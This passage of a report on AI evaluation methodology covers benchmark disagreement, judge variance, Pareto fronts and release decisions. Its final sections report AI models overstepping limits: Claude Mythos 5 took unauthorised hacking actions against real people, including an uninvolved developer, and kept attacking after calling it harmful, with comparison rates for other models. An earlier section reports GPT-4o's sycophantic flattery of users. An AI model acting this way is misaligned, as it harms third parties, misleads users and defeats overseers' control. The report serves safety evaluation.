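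Desai and colleagues also report that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. That result is harder to interpret because the comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge model while none of the others did. This makes it hard to separate the effect of using a judge model instead of fixed rules from the effect of testing refusal instead of capability. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with other multiple-choice tests, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule.

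### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how the comparison can expose a misleading label. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

Desai and colleagues compared BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring signs. The correlation with reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a test of reasoning than of bias. As a check, they did the same for OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its rankings were much closer to those of other over-refusal benchmarks than to those of any group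 of capability benchmarks.

The BBQ result is less conclusive than it may sound. Bias benchmarks barely agree with each other, so BBQ accuracy could be closer to the reasoning tests than to other bias benchmarks without being very similar to either. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may be what BBQ and the reasoning tests share. Either explanation is still a problem for a developer who reports BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias. BBQ was the only bias benchmark Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

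### Splitting the variance

A crossed design also shows how much each cause contributes. In the table of short and long prompts, B's lead over C is 5, 6, −10 and −11 points, averaging −2.5. The lenient scorer adds 8 points to this average and the strict one subtracts 8. Changing the prompts makes no difference on average, and each cell has a remainder of half a point. The squared contributions are 64 for the scorer, 0 for the prompts and 0.25 for the remainder, so the scorer accounts for 99.6% of the variance in the lead.

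*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, does this for many models, items and judges at once. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses it to calculate the error in comparisons between models:

σ²<sub>mi</sub>/n<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>mj</sub>/n<sub>j</sub> + σ²<sub>mij</sub>/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>) + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>r</sub>).

Here n<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>j</sub> and n<sub>r</sub> are the numbers of items, judges and repeated runs. The first term is the error from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular items, the second is from judges favouring particular models, the third is from particular combinations of model, item and judge, and the last is from variation between runs. *Reliability* is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²<sub>m</sub>, divided by that variance plus the error.

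The term for judges favouring particular models doesn't contain n<sub>i</sub>, so adding items can't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed σ²<sub>m</sub>/(σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>mj</sub>). Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments. For questions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, it was 0.80 with six current judge models, and 0.60 when the panel also included a weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which judges the tester considers acceptable.

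Those ceilings apply when judges give each response a score from 0 to 5. When Anand asked four judges which of two responses was better, the ceiling rose to 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00. Only 11 systems had complete results, but even the low end of that interval is above every ceiling from the scoring method. Asking for a preference introduced a different measurement effect, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Testers can cancel most of this advantage by showing each pair in both orders.

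Repeating an identical test reduces only the last term. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Repeated runs with one judge and one wording of the instructions agreed almost perfectly, with a median of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when other judges and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Because the data are simulated, the example shows how the method works but not how large these effects usually are.

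Messing estimated how much different sources contributed to the variance in the estimated average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded the work. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four AI models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

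The 43.8% reflects how harsh each judge was overall, which needn't affect the ranking, so it doesn't mean that judges caused almost half of the differences between models. Messing's analysis has no term for judges favouring particular models. The percentage is also uncertain, because three judges provide little information about how much judges vary in general. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variation in severity among three judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

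Gringras examined how much a model's safety ranking depends on the benchmark. Across five models, four benchmarks and four setups (three scaffolds and direct use), the interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good for ranking the models. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. Five models are too few to show whether a combined score is reliable, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on one.

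The percentages also depend on whether the analysis uses individual responses or averages. When Gringras analysed 60,112 individual responses and included a sixth model, the interaction between model and benchmark explained only 1.9% of the variance. Most of the rest was variation from one response to another, which largely disappears in an average. The two figures are shares of different totals, so they don't contradict each other.

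None of these methods can detect a mistake that every judge makes. Kishore simulated this by making all the judges reward longer answers. The judges agreed with each other, and their average correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with the length of each answer.

### Working through a disagreement

The order of the checks matters, because an early one can make the later ones unnecessary. A tester with two conflicting rankings could proceed as follows:

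1. Rerun both tests. If the order of the models changes with everything else fixed, the original gap may have been chance. New items of the same kind are a harder test than repeating the old ones. The tester should also confirm that the reruns are genuine. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

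2. Swap the scorers. This is cheap because the tester can reuse the saved responses. If the order follows the scorer, people should read a sample of the responses on which the scorers disagree and decide which verdicts match the harm that concerns them. They should also check whether either scorer rewards something irrelevant, such as length.

3. Swap the prompts and match the conditions. Rewording the same requests should come before borrowing the other benchmark's prompts, since new requests may also change the construct. The models should have the same answer format, scaffold and tools in both tests. For open models, the tester can also see whether the conflict survives equal training on each benchmark, which roughly halved the disagreement between capability benchmarks.

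4. Ask whether the constructs differ. This takes more benchmarks for each construct and a few dozen models, because correlations from seven or even eighteen can mislead. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measure different constructs. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two groups, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was similar, at −0.48, when they replaced their default judge model on four of the benchmark sets.

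## Ways to report disagreement

Suppose the checks confirm that A, B and C differ in the way the table shows. A tester who doesn't want to average the differences away can publish the table. With three models and three metrics, it has nine numbers, and a buyer can see how weak B is against prompt injection. But a table of 20 models and 15 metrics has 300 numbers, and few readers will compare them all. Shorter formats are easier to read, but they all leave out some information.

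Rank intervals, which the leaderboard examples used to show chance variation, can also show how much a model's rank depends on the metric or the test conditions. A, B and C each have an interval of 1st to 3rd across the metrics, so a buyer learns only that none of them ranks first on every metric.

Rank intervals are more useful for longer lists. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on the speed, energy use and memory use of the correct code they wrote in seven programming languages. On 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-6 Astra came between 1st and 5th for speed in every language, and Grok 4.6 between 11th and 13th. Gemini 3.8 Flash came 2nd in C++ and 10th in Python. A team that hasn't chosen a language can rule out Grok from its interval alone. But Gemini's interval would be of little use to a C++ team unless the report also gave the model's rank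 in each language.

### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each has the highest score on one metric. All three dominate the weak model from the earlier example, which scored 70, 10 and 0. A report based on dominance would put that model below the others and leave A, B and C unranked against each other. Such a ranking is a *partial order*, and the models that no other model dominates form the *Pareto front*.

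Dominance needs neither weights nor a common scale. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering, because it leaves some pairs unranked. Adding another model or counting a metric twice never changes the order of two models. A dominated model can't have the highest average under any positive weights, so a buyer can safely drop it, as long as the metrics cover everything the buyer cares about, including price.

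However, dominance often ranks very few pairs of models. If two models are equally good and *m* metrics are independent, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2<sup>*m*</sup>, or 25% for three metrics and 0.2% for ten. If one model is ahead on every metric but trails by a tenth of a point on the last, it doesn't dominate, even if that gap is only noise.

Rua and colleagues deal with noise by counting only statistically significant differences. In their version, a model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one metric and significantly worse on none. On the LeetCode problems, GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the 12 other models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which did not differ significantly from it on any metric.

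On ten heavier programs, Astra dominated every rival except Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. GLM solved only 22 of its 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from Astra. A model can therefore stay on the front because there is little data about it, so a report should show how many measurements each model has.

Rua and colleagues say that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting of the metrics. That is true of exact dominance, but a difference on one metric can be real even if it is too small for a test to detect, and a buyer who cares mainly about that metric might be better off with the dominated model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses exact scores for the front and reports uncertainty separately, as notes on pairs of models. It also restricts each front to results from the same test context.

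Voting sites can publish a front too. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses people's votes to estimate separate scores for code, mathematics and instruction following, and excludes a model from the front only if a rival has a higher score on all three. Three models remained. Reliable estimates take many votes, so the method chooses which comparisons to collect as it goes.

### Dominance across many datasets

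The Pareto front can be especially uninformative when testers run models on many datasets. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, give an example that includes two classifiers, here called K and L, with an accuracy and a speed on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
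| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Neither L nor K dominates the other, since each is better on two datasets. But three of L's results match three of K's, though on different datasets. The remaining result is slow for both, with an accuracy of 0.99 for L and 0.96 for K. Someone who expects to encounter all four kinds of dataset equally often should therefore prefer L, however they weigh speed against accuracy.

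Under *generalised stochastic dominance*, L dominates K if L's expected utility is at least as high as K's for every utility function that fits the metrics. In this example, the function must increase with accuracy and speed. It must also reflect the size of differences in accuracy, but only the order of "slow", "medium" and "fast". The *GSD-front* contains the models that no other model strictly dominates in this sense, and it is never larger than the Pareto front.

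Jansen and colleagues computed both fronts for the seven methods in the earlier OpenML example, which covered accuracy and speed on 80 datasets. All seven were on the Pareto front, which excludes a method only if the same rival beats it on every dataset. Only random forests, single decision trees and k-nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front.

The shorter list no longer shows which dataset produced which result. A user whose data resemble dataset 4 should choose K, even though L dominates it. The method also can't help with A, B and C. Each has only one score per metric, so there is nothing to rearrange.

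### The weights under which each model wins

Another format keeps the average but shows how the winner depends on the weights. Let *t*, *r* and *p* be the weights on task success, refusal and prompt injection resistance. They can't be negative and must sum to one, so every possible choice is a point in a triangle whose corners put all the weight on one metric. Two models tie along a line:

- A and B tie where 10*t* + 30*p* = 35*r*.
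- A and C tie where 20*t* = 30*r* + 15*p*.
- B and C tie where 10*t* + 5*r* = 45*p*.

The lines meet at weights of about 55%, 29% and 16%, where all three models average 78.2. They divide the triangle into regions with different rankings. If every point is equally likely, a model's chance of coming first is the area where it wins divided by the area of the whole triangle:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Average weights when it wins (*t*, *r*, *p*) |
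|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 41% | 39% | 68%, 11%, 21% |
| B | 18% | 33% | 49% | 36%, 58%, 6% |
| C | 62% | 26% | 12% | 21%, 34%, 45% |

A and B win about equally often, but B comes last on nearly half the triangle. With many metrics, testers estimate these shares by drawing weights at random. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) drew 100,000 sets of weights for an example in which a dean compares students.

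The technique is *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998. The last column shows the *central weight vector*. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes it as an inverse perspective, because it starts with a winner and finds the weights that would justify it. This column is probably the most useful to a buyer, who can check which set of weights is closest to their own priorities.

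The 62% depends on the assumption that all weights are equally likely, and there is no particular reason to believe this about buyers, so it is not the probability that C is the best model. The effect of this assumption also depends on how the columns are scaled. If the tester first rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, C's share falls to 43%, A's rises to 35% and B's to 21%. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution of weights as an input that somebody has to supply.

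A tester can report a range of weights under which a system has the highest average, without guessing how many buyers' weights fall in that range. For example, C has the highest average whenever task success gets at most 42% of the weight and injection resistance gets at least 19%.

Knowing a little about a buyer's priorities can also settle most of the question. If a buyer values a point of injection resistance at least as much as a point of task success, that rules out half the triangle, and C wins on 97% of the rest.

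*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons between pairs of AI responses. It keeps only the weights consistent with up to four of a person's earlier choices, and gives a verdict on a new pair only if the verdict holds under all the remaining weights. For the buyer above, that rule would still withhold a verdict because of the last 3%. The method assumes that a good score can offset a bad one, so a veto, such as rejecting any model that half of attacks can hijack, needs a separate rule.

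### From a ranking to a shortlist

A tester who would rather count metrics than weigh them can use a procedure from Gordienko and colleagues, which gives the most detailed result that pairwise majority can support:

1. If pairwise majority ranks all the models without a cycle, report the ranking. Patterns such as single-peaked rankings guarantee this, but the tester can also check directly.
2. If there is a cycle, look for a model that beats every other by majority, and report it as the winner.
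3. If no model does, report the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside the group, together with the conflicting results inside it.

Social choice theorists call the group in the last step the *Smith set*. Of the 80 OpenML datasets, 40 had a full ranking, 21 more had a winner, and 18 had a shortlist from the last step. On the remaining dataset, the group contained all seven methods. Conflict was much rarer on 63 datasets from another collection, PMLB, where the metrics were accuracy and two kinds of robustness. Of these, 51 had a full ranking and nine more had a winner.

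A, B and C form a cycle, so the smallest group contains all three and the procedure doesn't narrow the choice. If the weak fourth model were included, the procedure would at least exclude it.

The shortlist can also contain a model that nobody should choose. Suppose the candidates include a slightly worse copy of A, with scores of 89, 59 and 69. A dominates the copy, but the copy still makes the shortlist because it beats B on task success and injection resistance. The tester should remove dominated models before drawing up the shortlist.

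The procedure can also exclude good models. In the earlier Human Aging example, the most accurate version of GPT-4 came last by majority vote, although no other model dominated it. Gordienko and colleagues suggest counting the rankings from more important metrics more than once, but this brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Results from close votes can also be fragile. In one set of tests on HELM with accuracy, time and length as the metrics, shifting the models' running times by up to 10% could have changed the winner in about 14% of the cases that had a consistent ranking.

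### A disagreement index

A tester could keep the composite score and publish a second number beside it to warn readers when the metrics conflict. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes such a number for checking whether a system treats groups of people equally. For each pair of metrics *i* and *j*, the Fairness Disagreement Index uses two quantities:

- *D*<sub>ij</sub> is the average difference between the groups' scores on the two metrics, after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1.
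- *R*<sub>ij</sub> is the average difference between the groups' positions on the two metrics.

The index is the average of α*D*<sub>ij</sub> + (1 − α)*R*<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of metrics, and zero means perfect agreement. Alsayed sets α to 0.5 and leaves the effect of other values for later work.

With models in place of groups, the average *D* for A, B and C is 0.67 and the average *R* is 1.33, so the index is 1.00. A report could then give the result as "C: 81.7, disagreement: 1.00". This might prompt a reader to look at the full table, but it doesn't show where the conflict is. If the tester swapped the labels on the task success and injection resistance columns, both numbers would stay the same, but a buyer might choose a different model.

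The index has some of the same faults as the average it is meant to accompany. Adding a second refusal benchmark with the same scores as the first lowers the index from 1.00 to 0.84, because the two benchmarks agree perfectly. The index's range also depends on the number of groups. Completely reversed rankings differ by an average of two places with four groups and five places with ten, so a value of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in both cases.

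Alsayed tested the index on two face recognition models, treating values above 1 as substantial disagreement. The index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for the other. The four groups were based on the first letter of people's names, so the results don't measure bias between real demographic groups.

The disagreement itself may be partly an artefact of the direction in which each metric runs. In Alsayed's table of representative results, the group with the lowest accuracy also has the highest rates of both kinds of error, and the other groups follow the same order, so all three metrics rank the groups the same way. The formula gives 0.91 for this table, but 0.02 if the tester first reverses accuracy so that a high number is bad on every metric. Anyone who publishes a disagreement index should say which direction each metric runs and show the scores used to calculate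 it.

### The case for a single number

Many readers have good reasons to want a single ranking. All the policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. A buyer who gets a Pareto front of eleven models still has to pick one, and may do so less carefully than the tester would have.

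Development economists have had a similar argument about comparing countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, says that a composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, but that a badly built one can mislead policymakers. It advises testing how the ranking changes under other methods and letting readers break the total down into its parts.

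A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended judging sustainability with a *dashboard*, a small set of separate indicators. Its 2009 report compared a composite index to a single car gauge that adds the speed to the remaining fuel, which is useless to a driver who needs both numbers. The commission also acknowledged that dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure such as GDP. Ravallion, the critic of the Human Development Index, likewise preferred several credible measures to one index with trade-offs that nobody had defended.

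The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster replied that a dashboard can also leave out information, since separate figures for poor health and poor schooling don't show whether the same people suffer from both. Benchmark tables have the same problem. Suppose a tester scored task success and injection resistance on the same runs. Model A completes the task in 90% of runs and resists the attack in 70%, so it does both in somewhere between 60% and 70%. Model C does both in somewhere between 55% and 70%. The table doesn't show which model more often completes the task while resisting the attack, so a tester who cares about that should report the combination as its own metric.

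Evaluators can publish a composite score along with its components, as the United Nations does for the Human Development Index. Deciding which number to present most prominently is harder, because many readers will look no further.

### Choosing the main metric in advance

With many metrics, developers can choose to advertise the one that makes their model look good, and there is such a metric for each of A, B and C. A model can also win on a metric by chance. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent metrics at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that its model wins significantly on at least one.

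The usual remedy is to name the main metric before seeing the results, and then to publish all the others too. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show how much difference this can make. They asked a judge model to rank ten candidate answers, and at least 24 hours later sent it 100 identical requests to see whether it would give the same rankings. There were three ways to count agreement:

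| What had to stay the same | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| The top choice | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| The order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 (98.6%) |

Ten answers form 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, the ranking counts as changed even though the other 44 pairs keep their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by only one such swap.

Zhu and Zhang had decided beforehand that the whole ranking must match at least 99% of the time, so the judge failed. It would have failed on the other metrics too, since none of the three figures reaches 99%. But a team that chose its metric after seeing the results could have reported 98.6% and called the judge almost perfectly stable.

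Choosing a metric and threshold early doesn't guarantee that they are sensible. The requirement was probably too strict for someone who only uses the judge's top answer, and Zhu and Zhang recommend matching the metric to the claim it has to support. They also set the 99% threshold without first measuring how stable such judges usually are. When they later repeated requests within a single day, the rankings matched only about 80% of the time. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that the threshold was unattainable.

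A developer may also know a model's strengths before registering a main metric. B's developer, for example, could choose refusal because internal tests had already shown that B was good at it. The choice is more credible if someone without a stake in the result makes it, such as a buyer who wants an email assistant and names injection resistance as the main metric before asking for bids.

### Evaluation Cards

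Publishing every component helps only if readers can tell what each number measures. Evaluation Cards, a reporting system by Reuel and colleagues, gives every score a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader can start from the composite and work down to the result behind it.

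The cards also show whether the settings needed to rerun a test are public, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of the same result are comparable. Researchers can see the names of the missing settings. Other readers see by default a plain sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The cards give no grades and don't rank models by how well their developers document them.

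Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party, so readers could seldom check one report against another. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

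None of the benchmark records linked to a plan registered in advance. Some evaluators may have registered plans that the system's sources don't record, but readers of the cards currently can't check whether a headline metric was chosen before or after the results.

The 5% threshold ignores sample size, so chance alone could trigger a warning on a small benchmark. The comparison also covers only reports of the same metric. A card for B could show a warning that another laboratory had measured its refusal rate as 70% instead of 95%, but not that B ranks first on refusal and last on injection resistance.

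## When disagreement should change a deployment decision

A report can show that B ranks first on refusal and last on resistance to prompt injection, but the developer still has to decide whether to release it. If 60% of injection attacks succeed against B, that alone is a good reason to keep it out of an email assistant. A stronger claim is that disagreement is itself a warning, because conflicting scores suggest a fault that no test has found yet. On this view, the developer should slow down even if each score would be acceptable alone.

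### The argument from disagreement

Call a *hidden fault* anything wrong with a model that would change the release decision if the developer knew about it. The argument for slowing down then has four steps:

1. The metrics disagree about this model, and the cause isn't chance, the scorer or the test conditions.
2. Models with a hidden fault produce such disagreement more often than sound models do.
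3. The disagreement therefore makes a hidden fault more likely than it seemed before.
4. The increase is large enough to change the decision, given the cost of waiting and the cost of releasing a faulty model.

Most of the weight rests on the second step. Suppose that 5% of candidate models have a hidden fault, and that metrics disagree about 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, that gives:

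| | Metrics disagree | Metrics agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 models with conflicting metrics, 30 are faulty, so a conflict raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 14%. However, about six out of seven of these models are sound. If metrics conflicted as often for sound models as for faulty ones, the probability would stay at 5%, however large the disagreement was.

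Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds of a fault after = odds before × P(disagreement if faulty) / P(disagreement if sound).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is 3 in the example. Agreement is also evidence. Only 20 (2.6%) of the 780 models with agreeing metrics are faulty, so agreement should reassure a developer somewhat, but only to the extent that the metrics could have disagreed. Two tests that miss the same fault will agree about a model that has it.

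The fourth step depends on costs. Suppose a further test would catch 80% of hidden faults. If the probability of a fault is 5%, the test is worth running when a faulty release would cost more than 25 times as much as the test and the delay. If the probability is 14%, the threshold falls to about 9 times. The disagreement therefore changes the decision only when a faulty release would cost between about 9 and 25 times as much as the test and the delay. If it could cost a thousand times as much, the developer should run the test whether or not the metrics disagree.

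All of these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. A developer could review its own releases and compare how often metrics conflicted before those that went wrong with how often they conflicted before those that went well. Companies tend to write about the releases that went wrong, so published accounts provide the first rate but not the second.

### Expected conflict and surprising conflict

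Some conflicts are common even in sound models, such as a good score on a refusal benchmark and a bad one on an over-refusal benchmark. A conflict like this may matter to a buyer, but its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, meaning it is about as common in sound models as in flawed ones.

Disagreement between two metrics is more informative when they have been strongly correlated across past models. Suppose two refusal benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a correlation of 0.9. If a new model scores 10 points above average on the first, its expected score on the second is 9 points above average, with a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.4 points. If it scores 5 points below average on the second, that is 14 points below the prediction, more than three times the typical error. With a correlation of 0.3, the prediction would have been 3 points above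 average with a typical error of 9.5, so the same score would be only 8 points below the prediction, which is within the typical error.

This check is reliable only if the correlation behind it is. The correlation of −0.64 found across seven models vanished with eighteen, so evaluators who relied on it would have made confident predictions and mistaken many ordinary results for surprises.

Metrics that used to move together often diverge because someone has optimised one of them. Suppose each of two metrics measures a shared quality plus something the other doesn't, such as answer length, and that these two parts vary equally across a developer's candidate versions. If the developer picks a version that scores 20 points above average on the first metric, it should score only about 10 points above average on the second, because the other 10 points came from something only the first metric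 measures.

Training can open a wider gap than picking among existing versions, because it can produce new versions that raise the metric-specific part while the shared quality stays flat or falls. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Such a gap shows that the optimised score overstates the quality the metrics are meant to measure. Whether the model also has a fault serious enough to delay deployment depends on what the optimised metric rewarded. Users sometimes reward unnecessarily long answers, which are a nuisance, but they also reward some things that are dangerous.

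### Good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version, which run on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to go ahead because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong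 decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began returning users to the previous version.

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also among the measures in the company's A/B tests. A model would get good ratings whether it had become more helpful or had learned to please people, so the ratings did little to distinguish the two. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't come from the feedback used in training.

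This is the clearest case for treating disagreement as a warning, but it is only one case, and it became public because it went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease would have given the company little reason to stop this one.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from the same month, is a simpler example of optimisation. Meta advertised a second-place score on Arena that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked around 30th when Arena added it, and LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. A buyer would have been right to be suspicious of an Arena rank that looked too good beside the model's other results. But since that rank belonged to a different version, the buyer needed to test the version on offer.

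### Preferred answers and safe answers

Clinicians' preferences could also differ from their judgements of safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also graded answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, and a grade of −1 or −2 counted as a failure.

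GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score, but 18.0% of its harmlessness grades were failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest preference score and a failure rate of 7.2%. The intervals for their preference scores overlap (0.73 to 0.91 and 0.65 to 0.82), so a hospital choosing by preference alone could easily have picked the model with more than twice the failure rate. Across the twelve models in the results table, preference scores and harmlessness failure rates are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06).

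But Elhassan and colleagues stress that the models didn't answer the same mix of cases. Different specialties chose different models to test, and some specialties were much harder than others. The harmlessness failure rate was 31.2% in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. Case mix could therefore account for much of the 10.8-point gap between the top two models. The electrocardiogram images, which had the worst results overall, can't explain the gap because neither model received image tasks.

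Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of case mix and most of the conflict between metrics. Clinicians gave the answer they preferred a lower harmlessness grade than the other answer in only 4.0% of votes, the same grade in 42%, and a higher grade in 54%. So when the harmlessness grades differed, they preferred the answer with the higher grade in about 93% of votes. They gave their preferred answer a lower accuracy grade in only 2.1% of votes.

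That figure may slightly overstate the agreement between preference and harmlessness, because the same clinician gave both judgements and may have graded a favourite answer generously. In the 42% of votes where the answers tied on harmlessness, something else decided the winner, and longer answers tended to win. Preference votes are a poor substitute for a failure rate, since a model can win most of its comparisons and still give harmful answers in a large share of cases. But a hospital that saw the two rankings conflict should run both models on its own cases before concluding that doctors prefer dangerous answers.

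### A model that acted against its own stated judgement

The most serious recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real harm resulted.

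The model had referred to the developer as a simulated character, so it might have misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, to the notes the model had carried forward from its earlier work. They then let the model continue the task from these notes in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it, from the same notes, whether an attack would harm a real person.

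With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the notes that explicitly ruled out attacking, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model would have passed a safety test based only on its stated judgement, but failed one based on its behaviour. Unlike in the argument about hidden faults, the fault here is the behaviour itself, so it doesn't have to be inferred. The disagreement adds evidence about the first test. If a model can recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway, a developer can't replace the simulation with a question about the model's judgement, even though asking is easier.

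Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises with similar temptations. The table shows how often each model attempted the last step of an unauthorised attack, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it stopped short:

| Model | Attempted the last step | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
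| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was difficult. A developer shouldn't expect GPT-5.5's score to hold in an easier environment. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

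Some of the conflict may be an artefact of how one question was worded. In the replication of the original incident, six of seven models often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the developer was real, only three of the six (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

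GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently in a real network, though its attacks in the simulation still went beyond its instructions.

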